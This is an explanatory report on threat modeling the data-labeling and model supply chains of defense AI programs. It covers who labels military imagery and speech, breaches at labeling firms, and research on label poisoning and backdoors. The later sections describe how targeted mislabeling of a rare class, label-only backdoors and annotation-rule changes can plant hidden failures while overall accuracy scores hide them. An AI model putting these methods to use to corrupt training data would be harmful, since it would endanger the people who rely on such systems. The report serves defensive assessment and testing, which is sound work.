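# Threat modeling data labeling and model supply chains in defense AI programs with many contractors

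## What are the stages of a defense machine-learning pipeline, and who controls each?

Machine learning makes software from examples. To build a model that finds trucks in aerial photographs, a developer collects many photographs in which people have marked the trucks, and a training program adjusts a mathematical model until its marks match the human ones. The U.S. Department of Defense (DoD), which has also used the name Department of War since September 2025, often gets such models through a chain of organizations. A government office supplies data, a contractor trains the model, other firms label the data, and a commercial vendor may provide a model that already has some general ability to recognize objects. Engineers use the term "pipeline" for the whole sequence, from data collection through labeling, training and testing to fielding and updates.

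Every organization in that chain can affect how the finished system behaves, and so can anyone who bribes, tricks or hacks one of them. A threat model is a structured account of who might attack a system, where, with what access and for what purpose. Writing one starts with knowing what each organization does.

### An invented vehicle detector

The program in this example and its numbers are invented. A program office, the government team that buys a system and answers for it, wants a drone that spots vehicles on the ground and identifies each as a car, truck or armored vehicle. The office supplies imagery from earlier flights. A prime contractor, the company that holds the contract with the government, cuts the imagery into 1,000,000 small square tiles and trains a model on them. The contractor hires a labeling firm, whose workers draw a box around each vehicle and choose its type from a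 menu. The firm has more tiles than its workers can handle, so it passes some to a subcontractor. Because training a vision model from scratch is expensive, the prime contractor starts from an open-weight model, whose internal numbers the vendor publishes for anyone to download.

Checking how closely real labeling contracts resemble this one would require procurement records, but the stages are ordinary. In *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape*, Smith and Ingram (2025) of Sandia National Laboratories describe much the same sequence for AI systems in general and find an additional opening for attackers at each step.

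### From imagery to updates

The first stage is collection. Drones record footage, and someone in government decides which flights' footage to supply to a contractor for use under the contract. Contracting officers call data supplied this way government-furnished data. Whoever chooses the flights also decides what the training data leaves out. If every flight took place in summer, the detector will not be trained on snow-covered trucks before it is used in the field.

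People then label the tiles, because the detector is trained by supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples that come with the right answer attached. Testers call those answers "ground truth," but a label records only what a worker, looking at a few dozen pixels, took the object to be, and it can be wrong. Smith and Ingram consider data preparation especially exposed to supply chain attacks because it relies on outside data sources, third-party tools and human annotators. The contractor also crops and rescales the tiles at this stage, and a corrupted software library could distort a million images without anyone noticing.

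The pretrained model is a file of weights, the numbers that determine how the model turns an image into an answer, together with the code needed to run it. According to the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), a computer-vision model may have hundreds of millions of these numbers, and they generally have no straightforward interpretation in terms of the problem the model is meant to solve. An engineer therefore can't tell what the model will do by reading the file. ODNI, the office that oversees the US intelligence agencies, said in a 2022 paper that developers retrain existing models on new data for new tasks because training is expensive. It also warned that developers frequently download these models from open repositories, where an adversary may already have tampered with them.

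The retraining, called fine-tuning, is a loop. The contractor's software feeds the model a tile, and the model produces boxes. A formula called the loss function measures how far those boxes are from the ones the labeling workers drew. The software then adjusts the weights slightly to shrink the gap and moves on to the next tile. Over the course of a million tiles, the vendor's general-purpose model becomes a vehicle detector. The basic loop doesn't check whether labels are correct, so if the workers label tanks as trucks often enough, the model will learn to do the same.

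Testing checks whether the model has learned something general by using images it has not trained on. The program office has a strong influence on this stage. According to the National Academies, the Air Force office that manages a program develops its test master plan, which contains the thresholds, evaluation criteria and decision points. *Test and Evaluation of Evolving AI Systems* (2024), from DoD's Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO), divides testing into four kinds: tests of the model on its own, of the model inside a larger system, of the help it gives its users, and of its performance on representative missions against realistic adversaries. The test images also need labels, and if the firm that labeled the training images labels these too, its errors will be in the labels used to score the model.

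After a model passes testing, engineers usually shrink it to fit a drone's small onboard computer, for instance by rounding its weights from 32-bit numbers to 8-bit ones. Smith and Ingram cite academic work in which the rounding itself triggers hidden misbehavior, so a clean test of the full-size model doesn't rule out misbehavior in the version deployed on the drone.

After that, the model keeps changing. The Department of Defense's *DoD Artificial Intelligence Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide* (2025) describes a life cycle that is "not necessarily linear," with new training data, additional models or a different technical approach arriving while the system is in use. An update to the vehicle detector might reopen earlier stages of the pipeline, with 50,000 tiles from a new region, another round of labeling and perhaps a newer release of the vendor's model.

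The table sets out the invented program as it would stand if nobody had negotiated any special access.

| Stage | Party in control | What that party can change | What it cannot see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplying imagery | Program office | Which flights and scenes go in; the image files before delivery | Who labels each tile; what the vendor trained its model on |
| Labeling | Labeling firm | Boxes and vehicle types; how much work goes to the subcontractor | The history of the imagery; how the contractor uses the labels; who is at the subcontractor's screens |
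| Subcontracted labeling | Subcontractor | Boxes and vehicle types on its share of the tiles | The other tiles; the model; possibly the purpose of the work |
| Pretrained model | Vendor | The weights, the model's design and the code that comes with it | Who downloads the model, and for what; the program's own data |
| Preparation and fine-tuning | Prime contractor | Cropping and scaling; the training code; the final weights | The vendor's data; working conditions below the labeling firm; how the imagery was handled before delivery |
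| Testing | Government test team, under the program office's plan | Test scenes and pass marks | The training run and the labeling records |
| Fielding and updates | Prime contractor, with the program office's approval | The compressed model; new data and new weights | What the vendor altered between releases; field conditions that nobody reports back |

The people in the second and third rows are easy to overlook. In its cybersecurity guide, the Department of Defense lists seven roles as essential to the security of data and models during development, including data engineers, lawyers, privacy officers, cybersecurity teams and end users. The list omits labeling workers, even though their judgment defines the right answer in the loop described above.

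### Trust boundary, provenance, poisoning, backdoor

A trust boundary is a point where data, code or a model passes from one party's control to another's. For example, the labeling firm's finished files cross one when they arrive on the prime contractor's server. The contractor cannot monitor the files before they arrive, but it is responsible for them afterward. A tile that the subcontractor labels goes from the program office to the contractor, then to the labeling firm, then to the subcontractor. Its label returns to the labeling firm and then to the contractor, for a total of five trust boundaries crossed before training begins.

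Provenance is the record of where data or a model came from and who changed it. For one tile, a good record would give the flight, the date, the subcontractor's worker who drew the box and the reviewer who later moved its edge. *AI Data Security* (2025), which the US National Security Agency (NSA) wrote with the FBI and other US and foreign agencies, recommends keeping such records in a cryptographically signed ledger that accepts additions but no deletions, so that no single party can alter data unnoticed.

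Integrity controls such as this ledger catch changes made after collection, but they don't catch data that was already bad when it arrived. *Securing data in the AI supply chain* (Sherman, 2025) explains this limit with the example of data that a developer copies from the internet. Similarly, a signature on a wrong label proves only that the label has not changed since the worker drew it.

Data poisoning means altering training data or labels so that the trained model misbehaves. The simplest kind is label flipping. For example, if a worker at the subcontractor marks armored vehicles as trucks, the fielded detector tends to do the same. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, distinguishes poisoning that degrades a model's overall performance from poisoning that affects only a few chosen cases. Testers can usually detect general degradation from ordinary accuracy scores, but an attack on one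 vehicle type in one setting may barely change those scores.

A backdoor is hidden behavior that appears only when the input contains a trigger the attacker chose. In the standard demonstration, from 2017, researchers added a small patch to some training images and changed those images' labels. In one example, the model read ordinary stop signs correctly but misread a stop sign with a yellow square on it as a speed limit sign. In the invented program, the detector might find every truck except those with a certain pattern painted on the roof.

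That attack is hard to carry out because, as NIST notes, a backdoor planted through data requires control over both the training data and, later, the inputs the model receives in use. Someone has to get the pattern into the tiles, and someone else, perhaps a year later, has to paint the trucks. A foreign military could plausibly do both, but a disgruntled labeling worker could do only the first and might have no interest in the second.

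### What a threat model contains

Each entry in a threat model for the vehicle detector would have six parts. In one example, the asset, or thing worth protecting, is the set of labels on armored vehicles. The adversary is a foreign intelligence service. Its access comes through a worker at the labeling subcontractor, and its goal is a detector that misses one type of vehicle. The likelihood is the team's estimate of how likely this adversary is to try and succeed. The consequence is that the drone flies over a column of armored vehicles and does not report it. Published frameworks arrange these parts differently, and the likelihood is hard to quantify.

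Access deserves the closest attention because the division of labor largely determines it. NIST sorts attackers partly by what they control: the training data, the labels, the model, the source code, the inputs that reach the fielded model, or only the ability to query it. The parties in the table hold these powers unevenly. Imagery suppliers control the images but have no access to the labels. The labeling firm controls the labels, and it can't alter the images as long as the contractor attaches the returned labels to its own copies of the tiles. The vendor controls the starting weights but not the program's data. Only the prime contractor can touch images, labels, code and weights, so a threat model that covers foreign labeling firms but not the contractor's own training servers omits the party with the most access.

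What an attacker knows also depends on their position in the pipeline. NIST calls an attack "white-box" when the attacker knows everything about the system, "black-box" when the attacker knows almost nothing, and "gray-box" when the attacker's knowledge falls in between. Most insiders in a divided pipeline have this partial knowledge. The subcontractor knows the tiles but has never seen the model. The vendor may not know that the program exists, even though it knows the model's design in full.

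A test team needs all this because it cannot test everything. The Department of Defense acknowledges in its testing guidebook that traditional comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components, partly because the models are sensitive to small changes in input and their outputs depend on training data in complicated ways. Jordan and Sparrow (2025) write in *Early and Developmental Test and Evaluation of AI-Enabled Systems*, a briefing on the guidebook from the Institute for Defense Analyses, that the effect of corrupted training data is difficult to detect.

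NIST recognizes three broad goals for an attacker: making a system unavailable, making it give wrong answers, and extracting private information from it. Across the seven stages in the table, that makes 21 combinations, before accounting for vehicle type, trigger or level of attacker knowledge. A test team may have time for only a handful of serious attempts.

The research literature is a poor guide to which attacks to test. Much of it concerns attackers who compute tiny, optimized changes to an image, often with full knowledge of the model's weights. Smith and Ingram warn that attacks from academic papers may fail under real conditions. They argue that ordinary hacking aimed at the AI part of a system is often more practical, provided the attacker already has access to the relevant computers. For the vehicle detector, the choice might be between an outsider who must calculate a new disturbance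 for each frame the drone's camera takes and an intruder who has one password to the labeling firm's server. A team that judges the stolen password more likely should start by altering labels in a copy of the training set and seeing what the retrained model does. The team records that judgment and the reasons for it in the threat model, so that someone with better information about the labeling firm can correct it.

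### Who can vouch for the whole

That information is scattered among the parties, and none of them can vouch for every stage. The program office has its flight records, the labeling firm can say how it reviews finished work, the subcontractor knows whom it hired, and the vendor knows some, though perhaps not all, of what went into its model. Sherman observes that companies that supply datasets and models are often consumers of them too, and that the organization hosting a dataset may not have made it.

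Official advice goes much further than this. ODNI says an organization judging a pretrained model needs deep knowledge of where the model came from, how its makers trained it and on what data, and who had access to it along the way. According to TechInformed's *NSA and allies issue AI supply chain risk guidance*, the allied agencies say effective risk management depends on full visibility of a system's supply chain, and they tell organizations to identify their suppliers and subcontractors. The program office in the example could probably obtain the subcontractor's name, but it would have a harder time learning who drew the boxes on a given tile and whether anyone pressured that worker.

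The NSA suggests that buyers consider requiring formal certification that a supplier's data or model is free from known compromised data. Because this covers only known compromises, a vendor that got its training images from strangers could honestly sign even if some of them had been tampered with. Jordan and Sparrow note that access to a contractor's data improves testing, and that the government has to contract for the contractor's intellectual property if it wants it. If a program office leaves that access out of the contract, its testers may have little more than the finished model to work with.

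The prime contractor has the most complete view of the pipeline because it handles the imagery, the labels and the weights. But when it signs off on the finished detector, it also vouches for the work of a subcontractor whose staff it has never met and for a vendor's training set it has never examined.

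## Who labels military data, and what does the government know about them?

The people who label data for the US military have included anonymous gig workers, former baristas in St. Louis and office staff in Virginia who must qualify for top-secret clearances. The government's knowledge of these workers varies just as widely.

### Anonymous crowds

Project Maven, the Defense Department's best-known computer-vision program, began in 2017 to help Air Force analysts sort thousands of hours of drone video. Google joined as a subcontractor to ECS Federal, a technology company. According to emails that The Intercept obtained, Google sent raw images and labeling instructions to another company, CrowdFlower, in October 2017. CrowdFlower, which later changed its name to Figure Eight, split such jobs into tiny tasks and offered them to people who had signed up on its website. Sites of this kind paid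 as little as $1 an hour.

Will Pleskow, an account executive at Figure Eight, told The Intercept that the workers who labeled Maven's images did not know they were working for Google or the military. Customers could show their names, but most stayed anonymous. One former worker said that workers were usually given a reason for a task but not told which company would receive the data. Figure Eight had many users in Venezuela, Indonesia and Russia as well as in the United States. It is not known where the Maven labelers lived, so some may have been in Russia.

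The contracts ran from the Pentagon to ECS Federal to Google to CrowdFlower, with the workers who labeled the data at the end of the chain. Public records tend to cover only the agreements near the top. Tech Inquiry, a group that researches government contracting, cites the Defense Department inspector general's count of Maven's agreements between September 2018 and February 2020: three contracts with ECS Federal, one with a company called MORSE and a cooperative agreement with Carnegie Mellon University. The count starts after CrowdFlower's documented work, but it would have left CrowdFlower out anyway because it covers only direct agreements. Reporters can't easily get more information because, according to Lawfare, Maven has been exempt from their freedom-of-information requests for years, starting soon after Google's role became a public controversy in 2018.

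Crowds have also labeled speech. Appen, a company founded in Sydney, claims a workforce of a million people and sells recordings and transcripts used to teach computers languages. Military agencies awarded it contracts worth $17 million between 2005 and 2020, according to Pulitzer Center's *Gig Workers in Africa Have Been Helping the US Military* (2026), an investigation by the Bureau of Investigative Journalism. About $145,000 of that was for work connected with the Rivet Joint, a US Air Force spy plane that intercepts communications. Two other contracts mention Somali, a language for which little training data exists. Sanctions made it hard to hire people in Somalia, so Appen looked for Somali speakers in Kenya.

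One of them, whom the reporters call Ismail, transcribed Somali audio while living in the Kakuma refugee camp in northern Kenya. He and his friends used to ask each other what the recordings were for. The platform hid even the project manager's name. A former manager of Somali teams, who knew that some projects were for military agencies, often couldn't find out how the customer would use the data either.

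The reporters could not connect the contracts to the workers. They could not establish whether Ismail's tasks were part of a defense contract. They also could not tell whether the Air Force used Appen's data to process intercepted speech, test a new capability or train the plane's crew, and they found no evidence tying the two Somali contracts to the Rivet Joint. Appen did not respond to their questions. Most of the military units that received their freedom-of-information requests did not answer or said they had no relevant records, and one sent 720 pages that were entirely blacked out.

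### Sequoia

The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyzes satellite and aerial imagery for the military and the intelligence agencies, took over Maven in 2022 and has since moved toward a very different labeling workforce. In July 2024, it gave Scale AI, a large commercial labeling firm, a one-year, $24 million contract to supply labels for Maven. On September 25, 2025, according to NGA's *Contract Announcements*, it awarded a much larger labeling contract, called Sequoia, to Enabled Intelligence, a company in Falls Church, Virginia, that opened in 2020.

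NGA can order up to $708.3 million of work under the Sequoia contract, as needed. Washington Technology's *Enabled Intelligence books $708M data labeling contract* gives its length as three years with an option for four more. If NGA spent the full amount evenly over seven years, it would spend about $101 million a year, roughly four times the value of Scale AI's one-year contract. The labels will serve Maven and other programs across NGA and the Defense Department.

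Enabled Intelligence does all its labeling in-house and sends none of it abroad, according to Observer's *This A.I. Startup Hiring Neurodivergent Workers Beats Scale AI*. In late 2025 it had more than 130 employees, about 60 percent of them neurodivergent. Its chief executive, Peter Kant, considers neurodivergent people unusually good at sustained, detailed visual work. Many employees came through Melwood (2025), a nonprofit that trains people with disabilities and runs boot camps where they practice marking aircraft, vehicles and train tracks in satellite images. Kant told Wyman, in *AI startup seeks neurodiverse workforce in downtown St. Louis*, that candidates typically also take an online labeling test. According to the same article, the company planned about 50 jobs at a second office in the city.

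In a job posting titled *Geospatial AI Data Annotator*, Enabled Intelligence asks for US citizens who can work on site in Falls Church during business hours and offers $20 to $24 an hour. Applicants must be eligible for a clearance covering Top Secret and "sensitive compartmented information," the category that protects intelligence sources and methods. Eligible applicants may not yet hold a clearance, but the company also labels unclassified data, so a new hire could presumably start on that while waiting. The number of its labelers with active clearances does not appear to be public.

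The full request for proposals is not public either, since NGA (2024) posted it only on a classified website. The nearest public guide to what the agency can demand is NGA's *Classified Work Performance Security Requirements* (2025), standard terms it attached to a research announcement. Under those terms, contractor staff doing top-secret work must take a polygraph test if NGA asks for one. They enter a continuous vetting program, report foreign travel and foreign contacts, and work in rooms that NGA or another agency has accredited. They may not bring in phones, cameras or flash drives. NGA can also approve people without clearances for unclassified work, after a lighter background check if they handle controlled information. Foreign nationals need prior written permission. If Sequoia has similar terms, the government knows more about a labeler in Falls Church than most employers know about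 their staff.

It is less clear who else takes part. Breaking Defense's *Startup Enabled Intelligence nabs NGA's $708 million AI training contract* quotes a press release in which Enabled Intelligence named its partners as BAE Systems, the satellite-imagery company Vantor, Whiteboard Federal "and others." The company has not said what each one does. In August 2026 it added a subcontractor, Seekr, which will build AI agents to speed up both labeling and quality checks on its government programs, according to Intelligence Community News' *Enabled Intelligence partners with Seekr on NGA, other IC contracts*. NGA can give a polygraph test to the engineers who build an agent, but checking the agent's reliability requires technical testing. If similar agents suggest the labels and then help check them, they may repeat each other's mistakes.

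Another Enabled Intelligence posting, *Data Annotation Quality Control Analyst*, describes human reviewers who check finished labels for mistakes such as missed objects, wrong categories and false alarms, correct them, and report patterns of error to managers. Melwood and the Seekr announcement both put the company's accuracy at 95 percent or better, but neither explains how it was measured. If the figure meant that 5 percent of labels were wrong, a million boxes would include 50,000 bad ones. Most would be honest mistakes, and a reviewer would need some way to recognize the few that were deliberate.

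### Crowd, vetted and cleared workers compared

A vetted commercial workforce falls between the anonymous crowd and the cleared office. The employer knows who its labelers are, but the government has not investigated them. Digital Divide Data, for example, sells labeling by US citizens working in the United States. The company also claims in *defense, federal & public sector* to meet "NIST 800-705 standards," apparently confusing NIST's 800-series security publications with the intelligence agencies' 705 rules for secure rooms. A program office should ask which standard the company means.

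A single firm can use more than one kind of workforce. Scale AI has drawn on about 240,000 people in Kenya, the Philippines and Venezuela, according to Contrary Research, which writes reports for investors. For government work, it opened a center in St. Louis. Scale AI's *Scale STL* reports that the center hired more than 200 local people with no AI experience and produced 100 million labels for the Defense Department. Scale AI also reports that more than 100 of its team members have received clearances, so even its government staff may include both vetted and cleared workers.

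| | Anonymous crowd | Vetted commercial workforce | Cleared workforce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity checks | An account on a website; the customer may never learn a name | Employer checks identity and background, sometimes citizenship | Government investigation, then continuous vetting |
| Turnover | Probably high; people come and go task by task | Probably moderate; ordinary employment or contract work | Probably lower once cleared, though rapid hiring brings in many newcomers |
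| Knowledge of end use | Usually none | Varies; often the industry, sometimes the customer | Knows the work is for the government, perhaps not which system it serves |
| Cost | As little as $1 an hour | Ordinary wages plus screening | Roughly $18 to $24 an hour in advertisements, plus investigations and secure rooms |
| Scale | Up to a million people | From one office to many thousands of people | Hundreds at the firms described here |

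Labeling firms rarely publish turnover figures, so the turnover row is a judgment based on how they hire. The cost row also needs care. SuperAnnotate's *Mission-Ready AI Data* calls cleared analysts the most expensive labeling workforce, but the company sells labeling services and software and has a commercial reason to think so. Analysts are also not entry-level labelers. Scale AI's *Data Labeling Quality Specialist* (2024), an advertisement for work in St. Louis that required a willingness to get a Secret clearance, offered $18 to $24 an hour. Because that wage is modest, much of the extra cost of cleared labeling probably comes from the buildings, background investigations and the wait for clearance.

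An anonymous crowd is the easiest labeling workforce for an attacker to join, since almost anyone can open an account. The main protection is that the attacker has to find the right tasks among thousands of others. Vetting workers keeps out casual strangers and gives investigators identifiable people to start with when something goes wrong. It does much less to stop an employee who starts taking money from a foreign intelligence service years after the background check.

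Continuous vetting of cleared staff addresses that case, at least when the warning signs appear in travel reports or arrest records. Secure rooms block most remote access. But many of these measures are meant to keep secrets from getting out, and a labeler who wants to corrupt the data needs only to select the wrong vehicle type. NGA's security language requires contractors to run insider threat programs, so the agency plainly does not assume that cleared people stay loyal. A clearance doesn't protect a labeler from coercion, resentment or fatigue, or show that they can tell a truck from an armored vehicle in a blurry image.

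Fast growth makes odd behavior harder to spot, because colleagues and supervisors are well placed to notice it only after they have known someone for a while. Observer reported that Enabled Intelligence doubled its staff in the last week of October 2025 and had doubled it again by early November.

### Hiding the customer from the worker

Keeping the customer's name from labelers has a security purpose. A worker who has never heard of Maven can't tell a foreign intelligence officer which tasks belong to it or what kinds of objects the Pentagon is teaching its models to find.

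The images can still reveal what the labels are for. *Done Data Work?* (Kauffman, 2026) describes tasks on Amazon's Mechanical Turk platform from a requester called GeoHIVE, which paid 25 to 65 cents for a set of 10 to 15 overhead images. Krystal Kauffman, a former worker on the platform, marked cranes, whales and solar panels for years. Then the instructions changed to border crossings, with footpaths and tire tracks in a desert as examples. Kauffman stopped after a few sets and looked for the company behind GeoHIVE. It was Maxar, which had contracts with the Defense Department and the Department of Homeland Security and is now Vantor, one of the partners on Sequoia. Kauffman never learned who had ordered the border task, and there is no public sign that Vantor uses crowdworkers for Sequoia. But if one suspicious worker could identify the company with an internet search, a foreign intelligence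 service could too.

Secrecy also keeps workers from objecting. Google's employees knew about Maven, and after they protested and some resigned, Google announced that it would not renew its contract. The workers drawing the boxes at Figure Eight did not know about Maven, so they could not object to it. Kauffman proposes letting workers opt out of weapons and surveillance projects. This would not be technically difficult, since platforms already exclude people who don't own an iPhone from some tasks.

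A program office has its own reasons to care whether workers know what their labels are for. Workers who don't know can't tell a harmless mistake from a dangerous one, or notice that an instruction makes no sense for its purpose. Someone who discovers the purpose halfway through may feel tricked. Most will leave, as Kauffman did, but a few might stay and do the work badly on purpose. The program office doesn't know who the workers are, either. If testers trace a fault to a batch of crowd labels three years later, they can find the person who drew them only if every company in the chain kept its records.

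As a compromise, an employer doing cleared work can tell staff that they are labeling aircraft for the government and let them decline, while keeping the particular system secret.

### Leaks and tampering at labeling firms

Data theft exposes information to outsiders, while label tampering changes what a model learns. The security incidents confirmed at labeling firms in 2025 and 2026 exposed data, and the two best-known involved commercial customers.

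In 2025 Business Insider found that Scale AI had left 85 Google Docs, which it used to run projects for Meta, Google and xAI, open to anyone with the link. They held thousands of pages, including training data and at least seven confidential instruction manuals for Google's projects, according to TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files*. TechRepublic says outsiders could edit some of the files, while Malwarebytes' *Be careful what you put in "anyone with the link" Google Docs* (2026) says they could edit all 85. Scale later stopped its users from sharing such documents publicly.

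For a threat model, the ability to edit the files matters more than the ability to read them. Labelers follow written instructions, so a stranger who changed one line about how to mark a partly hidden object could shift thousands of labels without corrupting any workers. Neither account reports that anyone did this, and neither connects the files to Scale's military work. The Pentagon kept buying from the company. In May 2026 it awarded Scale a $500 million contract for sifting data and supporting decisions, five times the size of a deal from the previous September, according to Bloomberg's *Meta-Backed Scale AI Wins $500 Million Defense Department Deal* (2026).

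Mercor, which recruits doctors, lawyers and other experts to produce training data for companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, had a more serious breach in the spring of 2026. The breach began when hackers planted malicious code that collected login credentials in LiteLLM, a free software library that connects programs to AI services and that developers download millions of times a day. Mercor confirmed that it was "one of thousands of companies" affected (Nolan, 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*). The extortion gang Lapsus$ then claimed to have up to four terabytes of Mercor's data, and the company did not answer questions about that claim.

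Further details are less certain. The Next Web (2026), drawing on court filings and the hackers' own statements, lists source code, a user database, and about three terabytes of interview videos and identity documents, and says the breach may have exposed the names and Social Security numbers of more than 40,000 people. Meta paused its work with Mercor, according to TechRepublic's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach* (2026). By late April, Mercor faced at least seven class-action lawsuits, according to OECD's *Mercor Faces Lawsuits After AI Training Data Breach Exposes Sensitive Worker Information* (2026).

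The Mercor case shows a risk of vetting. A company that checks identities has to collect passports, face images and Social Security numbers. An anonymous crowd site has less of this data to steal. A thief who takes it learns whom to impersonate, bribe or threaten, so a leak can make later tampering easier, especially if it also includes the labeling instructions and the customers' plans.

Clarifai, a computer-vision company and Maven contractor, may have had a similar problem years earlier. A former employee's lawsuit alleges that in November 2017 the company discovered that someone in Russia, or using a Russian internet address, had broken into its systems. Axios' *AI company working on DOD project reportedly breached* (2018) cites an internal incident report, seen by Wired, which warned that the intruder could have compromised all of Clarifai's code and much of its customer data. The suit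 also alleges that a file on the server was "accidentally" deleted during the investigation. Infosecurity Magazine's *Clarifai Tries to Clear Up News of Compromised Server* reported that Clarifai called the allegations false.

None of these cases includes confirmed tampering with labels, but leaks are probably more likely than tampering to become public. Lapsus$ advertises what it steals because it relies on publicity to get paid, and journalists can easily check samples of stolen files. Someone who had changed a few thousand labels would want to keep it secret. The stolen credentials might also have allowed tampering, since a password that lets an intruder copy a dataset often lets the intruder change it. To rule out tampering, a customer would have to compare its labels with a copy made before the break-in and kept where the intruder couldn't reach it.

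## How much damage can a dishonest or compromised labeler do?

An intruder who steals a labeling firm's password and a labeler paid by a foreign intelligence service can both change the vehicle detector's labels. The damage depends less on how many labels they change than on which ones. In one experiment, a classifier lost less than one percentage point of accuracy when a fifth of its training labels were wrong. In another, 48 wrong labels left a model almost unable to recognize trucks.

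These results come from laboratories, because documented attacks through labeling firms are hard to find. *Data Poisoning Primer* (Hershkovitz, 2026), a memorandum from Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, lists insiders and annotation pipelines among possible attack routes. But its four main examples involve a chatbot, public web data, a propaganda network and a medical study.

Some bad labels are careless errors by people who hurry or misjudge what they see. Random sabotage is deliberate but has no pattern. Targeted mislabeling marks one class, such as armored vehicles, as another. Labels can also support a backdoor by attaching a wrong answer to examples that contain its trigger.

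| Kind of bad label | Access it needs | Effect on average accuracy | Effect on the targeted case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careless error | Labels | Small to moderate loss | No target |
| Random sabotage | Labels | Grows with the number of wrong labels | No target |
| Targeted mislabeling of one class | Labels | Small if the class is rare | The detector misnames or misses most of the class |
| Label-only backdoor | Labels, some knowledge of the images, and later the trigger in the field | Usually a loss of less than 3 points | Normal until the trigger appears, then failure |
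| Backdoor with altered images | Images, often labels too, and later the trigger in the field | Usually small | Normal until the trigger appears, then failure |

A labeler mostly can't carry out the attacks in the last row, because the contractor can keep its own copies of the tiles. These attacks include those that *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) calls clean-label attacks, in which the attacker alters the pictures but every label is correct.

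### Carelessness and random sabotage

Labelers of overhead imagery tend to make systematic mistakes, such as drawing outlines too loosely, skipping small objects or working from a map that doesn't quite line up with the photograph. *Benchmarking Geospatial Foundation Models under Calibrated Label Errors* (Saif, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) measured how such mistakes affect pretrained vision models. The study corrupted the training labels for ten collections of satellite and aerial images in four ways: shifting them, making them coarser, loosening the outlines and leaving objects out. Each kind of error was adjusted until the corrupted labels overlapped with the correct ones to the same degree. The study then trained the models on the corrupted labels and scored them against the correct ones.

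On aerial photographs of France, labels with an overlap score of 0.70 out of 1 lowered the models' scores by roughly 5 points on average. Randomly shifted labels did the least harm on all nine datasets where the team compared the error types, probably because shifts in different directions partly cancel out. In four of five comparisons, real errors from a mapping product or algorithm lowered scores more than simulated errors of similar severity. These models assigned a category to every pixel instead of drawing boxes, so the figures are only a rough guide to the effect on the vehicle detector.

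Saboteurs who choose wrong labels at random do even less damage. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) reports the effect of mislabeling 5 to 20 percent of two small image collections, one of handwritten digits and one of clothing. Two simple linear models visibly lost accuracy, but a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, never lost more than 0.75 points of accuracy. The vehicle detector is neither kind of model, but here too a saboteur would need many wrong labels to do much harm, and by then the harm would show up in ordinary test scores.

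### One class at a time

Wrong labels do far more damage when they are concentrated on a rare class. In *Poisoned Acoustics*, Dahme (2026) trained a small neural network to identify vehicles by sound, using about 9,600 recordings from intersections in Melbourne, then changed the labels on 48 truck recordings to "car" and retrained it. Over three runs, the retrained network classified an average of 95.7 percent of the trucks in the test set as cars, while its overall accuracy stayed at 87.6 percent.

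Overall accuracy is a poor warning sign here because trucks made up only 2.7 percent of the recordings, so a model that got every truck wrong would lose at most about 2.7 points. For any classifier, total failure on one class can't lower accuracy by more than that class's share of the test examples. If armored vehicles are 1 percent of the vehicles in the test tiles, a detector that labels all of them as trucks can still score 99 percent.

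The experiment is weaker evidence than its headline number makes it seem. The training set had only about 182 truck recordings, so those 48 labels were 26 percent of them. For 200 altered labels to be the same share of armored vehicles, the program's million labels could include only about 770 armored vehicles. The original network also wasn't very good. Cars made up 84.4 percent of the recordings, so always answering "car" would have come within about three points of the network's accuracy. If the network had originally recognized most trucks, missing nearly all of them after the labels were changed should have lowered its accuracy by about 2.6 points. Its accuracy didn't fall that much, which suggests it was already mistaking many trucks for something else.

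Testers can catch this attack by scoring each vehicle type separately, as Dahme recommends. According to *AutoDetect* (2025), a study of poisoning in military object detection, extensive testing would reveal a detector that fails on a whole class even without a trigger. That assumes whoever mislabeled the training tiles didn't label the test tiles too. An attack on a narrower target, such as armored vehicles parked under trees, would also be harder to catch because a test set may include only a few of them.

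A program office might want to know the smallest number of altered labels that would make its detector get a particular vehicle wrong. *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues, 2025) proves that finding this number is NP-complete even for linear classifiers, which are much simpler than a vision model. Every known exact method can therefore become too slow to use as the dataset grows, so the paper calculates a lower and an upper bound instead.

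### Backdoors from labels alone

Jha, Hayase and Oh (2023) showed in *Label Poisoning is All You Need* that wrong labels on clean images can be enough to plant a backdoor in an image model. Researchers had generally believed that this required tampering with the images, since a model can hardly learn to react to a pattern it has never seen. They changed 1,000 labels, or 2 percent, in CIFAR-10, a collection of 50,000 tiny training photographs in ten classes. Their trigger was a faint wave pattern across the whole picture. The trained model classified 99.4 percent of trucks with the pattern as deer, while its accuracy on ordinary pictures fell by less than two percentage points.

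The attack, called FLIP, needs few wrong labels because of how it chooses which images to mislabel. It starts with a model that has a conventional backdoor and searches for wrong labels that would push a new model in the same direction during training. Simpler selection methods, including picking labels at random, needed about ten times as many.

FLIP succeeds less often under less favorable conditions. With 1,000 changed labels, success fell to 81 percent and 48 percent on two other model designs. A trigger of three altered pixels worked only 21 percent of the time. In a test closer to the vehicle detector, the researchers retrained the last layer of a large pretrained vision model using labels designed to attack a small network. Success was 40 percent, even with 1,500 changed labels.

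The attacker also needs to know the training images, and the attack weakens the less they know. A worker at the subcontractor sees only one queue of tiles, and many of the labels that FLIP would change are in other people's queues. Someone who controls the labeling firm's server is much better placed to use FLIP.

An attacker has more options with an object detector than with a classifier. According to *ODPure* (2026), a backdoored detector can misclassify an object, miss it, or report one that isn't there. For a drone looking for armored vehicles, missing them is probably the worst of these failures.

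Zhao, Lang and colleagues (2025), in *CIS-BA*, produced the first two failures by changing annotations alone. Their trigger was an ordinary scene, a person holding an umbrella overhead. They found 1,779 images of it among the 118,287 training images in MS-COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs, and either relabeled the person as a stop sign or deleted the person's box. They then fine-tuned two widely used detectors from their standard pretrained weights. Both detectors scored less than one point lower on normal images. In new videos of people with umbrellas, the attacks succeeded in more than 95 percent of frames on average.

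This attack suits a labeling firm better than FLIP does because it needs no elaborate search for the right images. Anyone who can recognize the scene can apply the rule. An attacker could even introduce the rule by changing a line in the labeling instructions, like those in the editable Scale AI documents.

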